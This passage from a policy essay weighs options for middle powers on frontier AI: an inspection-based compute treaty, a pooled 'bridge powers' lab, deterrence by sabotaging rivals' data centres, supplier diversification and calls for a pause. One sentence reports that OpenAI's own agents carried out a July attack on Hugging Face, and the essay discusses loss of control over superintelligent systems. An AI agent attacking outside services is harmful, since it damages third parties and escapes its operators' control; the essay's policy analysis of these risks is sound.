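India would probably object more strongly. The new draft borrows heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never joined and considers unfair because it lets five countries keep their weapons. Indian developers would lose little computing power, but they would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train even a medium-sized model, and India and China still dispute their border.

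Russia would have to admit inspectors to sites that Ukraine has attacked. If it refused, the other members could deny it chips, but bombing a nuclear power's data centres isn't a believable threat. The Emirates could use their campus to run models but not to train large ones. Scher and colleagues also mention the option of moving key data centres to third countries that could seize them if a member withdrew. The Emirates and Kazakhstan would be obvious candidates because they have cheap energy and ties to both sides.

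Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet want any of this and outline a gradual route. Early stages include a joint declaration, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The American-Chinese incident channel fits these early stages, though neither government has promised to announce its training runs.

### A joint frontier project

In the Oxford memo, by contrast, Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers" to pool money, chips and researchers and build their own frontier models. Bridge powers are countries with considerable talent and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The memo cites Airbus and the European physics laboratory CERN as precedents.

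The memo names no members. France fits the definition, and India might, especially since a former chief scientific adviser to its government co-wrote the memo. The definition excludes China. Russia is an unlikely partner for European governments while it is under sanctions. The Emirates have the chips, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, and the partnership should rely as little as possible on foreign-owned computing power.

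The project would be expensive. The memo estimates that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $2.8 billion in 2027, and that the leading cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027. The IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget would pay for one leading run at 2026 prices. EFAI is the closest thing to the proposal so far, but its €160 million a year from private partners would cover about a sixth of such a run.

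Plans to expand computing power are also behind schedule. The authors expected five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the Commission hadn't chosen the sites by early December 2026. If all the chips that the memo counts in the G7 countries other than the United States worked together at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would take about 15 months to complete a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

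The memo is more optimistic about researchers. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for California long ago, and the memo offers little evidence that they would come back.

France would have to share control of a project that Macron has so far built around Mistral, and decide whether the company would be a contractor or a competitor. India would have to spend far more on training models, although its ministers care mainly about applications.

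### Whether another frontier developer helps restraint

A third frontier developer would give its members something to bargain with, because the United States and China couldn't agree on a lasting limit without them. A public laboratory might also be easier to stop than a company with shareholders. Under the proposal, the partnership would specialise in reliability, which could lead to safety methods that others adopt.

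But it would also shorten any pause the two leaders agreed on. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous. Abecassis and colleagues also count it as an advantage that members with different interests would find it hard to withhold the technology from others, but this would be a disadvantage if a model turned out to be dangerous.

On balance, the project would probably make restraint harder unless its members promised from the start to accept any limit that the United States and China both observed, and the memo doesn't propose such a promise.

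### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain an AI race without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) argues that a country can't tolerate a rival's attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence, because the country would be harmed whether the rival succeeded or lost control of the system. Large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. A rival could corrupt a training run, attack a power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The paper argues that if every government expects such sabotage, none will try to dominate. To keep sabotage limited, it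 recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres away from cities.

The biggest difficulty is deciding when to act. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but AI improves a little every month, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a data centre is serving customers or automating AI research. A country that attacks too early starts a conflict over an ordinary model, but waiting too long may make it impossible to stop a rival from building advanced AI. The draft treaty handles this better because it defines a violation as exceeding a set number of computing operations and calls for inspections first.

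Sabotage may also work only for a while. After the Iranian strikes, the Emirati government reportedly planned to spread out Stargate UAE, which would make the next attack harder. An attacker may also not know whether it succeeded. Yandex, for example, hasn't said whether Ukraine's drones damaged its supercomputers. Both attacks took place during wars, so they show little about how China or the United States would react to sabotage in peacetime.

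A government that believed in deterrence by sabotage might also retaliate for an accident. OpenAI took about a week to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and a government might mistake a similar accident for the start of a campaign against its laboratories.

This system would require little of Brazil or South Africa and give them little say. France and the Emirates would become possible targets because they host data centres for foreign companies, and France's largest planned campus is near Paris. India would have to protect its own sites and decide whether to threaten anyone else's. Russia might gain the most influence, because it can't build a leading model but could threaten to damage one. None of them would be any safer from an accident at a laboratory whose work stayed just short of provoking rivals to attack.

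### Keeping a choice of suppliers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) makes a more modest case for cooperation, arguing that no mid-sized country can match the United States or China in AI, but that together such countries can preserve "meaningful technological agency", including the ability to choose between the two. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, similarly recommends partnerships based on complementary strengths over "unattainable AI independence". France could contribute electricity and Mistral's engineers, for example, and India its customers and programmers. Both papers are more realistic about money than the Oxford memo.

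Chatham House, the British think tank, suggests working with laboratories such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek on smaller models that countries could produce by distillation and run cheaply. It describes the United Arab Emirates' alignment with the United States as a choice made from a position of strength.

Having a choice of suppliers would have reduced the harm from the June suspension, but it does not slow the suppliers' AI development. Countries that bargain with both the United States and China reward whichever offers the better model. If the United States and China agreed to a pause, these buyers could offer to support it in exchange for guaranteed access to existing models and chips.

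### Pressing the leaders to stop

On 21 September 2026, two days before Xi arrived in Washington, the Finnish president Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including von der Leyen for the European Commission and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Two BRICS members, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed, as did Kazakhstan. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

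The signatories want mandatory tests before release, independent evaluators and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could verify standards and bring governments together when AI passes agreed levels of ability. They don't ask anyone to stop or slow research, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report based on Politico. Stubb would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he is willing to place it outside the UN so that Trump doesn't reject it just for being part of the UN.

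France's absence is odd, since two months later Macron proposed certifying models before release. The call's most useful idea for a pause is a meeting triggered when a model reaches certain levels of ability, because governments would then have a set occasion to demand a pause. But they haven't agreed on which levels would trigger the meeting.

Others have asked for a halt. In February, Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* urged Britain to lead an international pause. Hunt sits in the House of Lords but wasn't announcing government policy. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* followed in June, and Miotti's (2026) *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* in September. Aguirre (2026), who works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, responded to leaders' speeches at the UN that month.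 His *Statement* welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. Voters may be more receptive to a halt than their governments are. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until developers can show that it is safe and controllable.

Mid-sized countries could put some pressure on the two leading countries if they were willing to accept the harm to themselves. The Netherlands could make ASML withhold its chipmaking machines and South Korea could hold back memory chips, which would slow the growth of computing power in both leading countries. The effect would take a year or more, because installed chips would keep working, and Washington would probably retaliate long before then. India and the EU could ban the sale of models trained above an agreed size. That would reduce American companies' revenue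 almost immediately, but it would also cut off Indian and European businesses from the best models.
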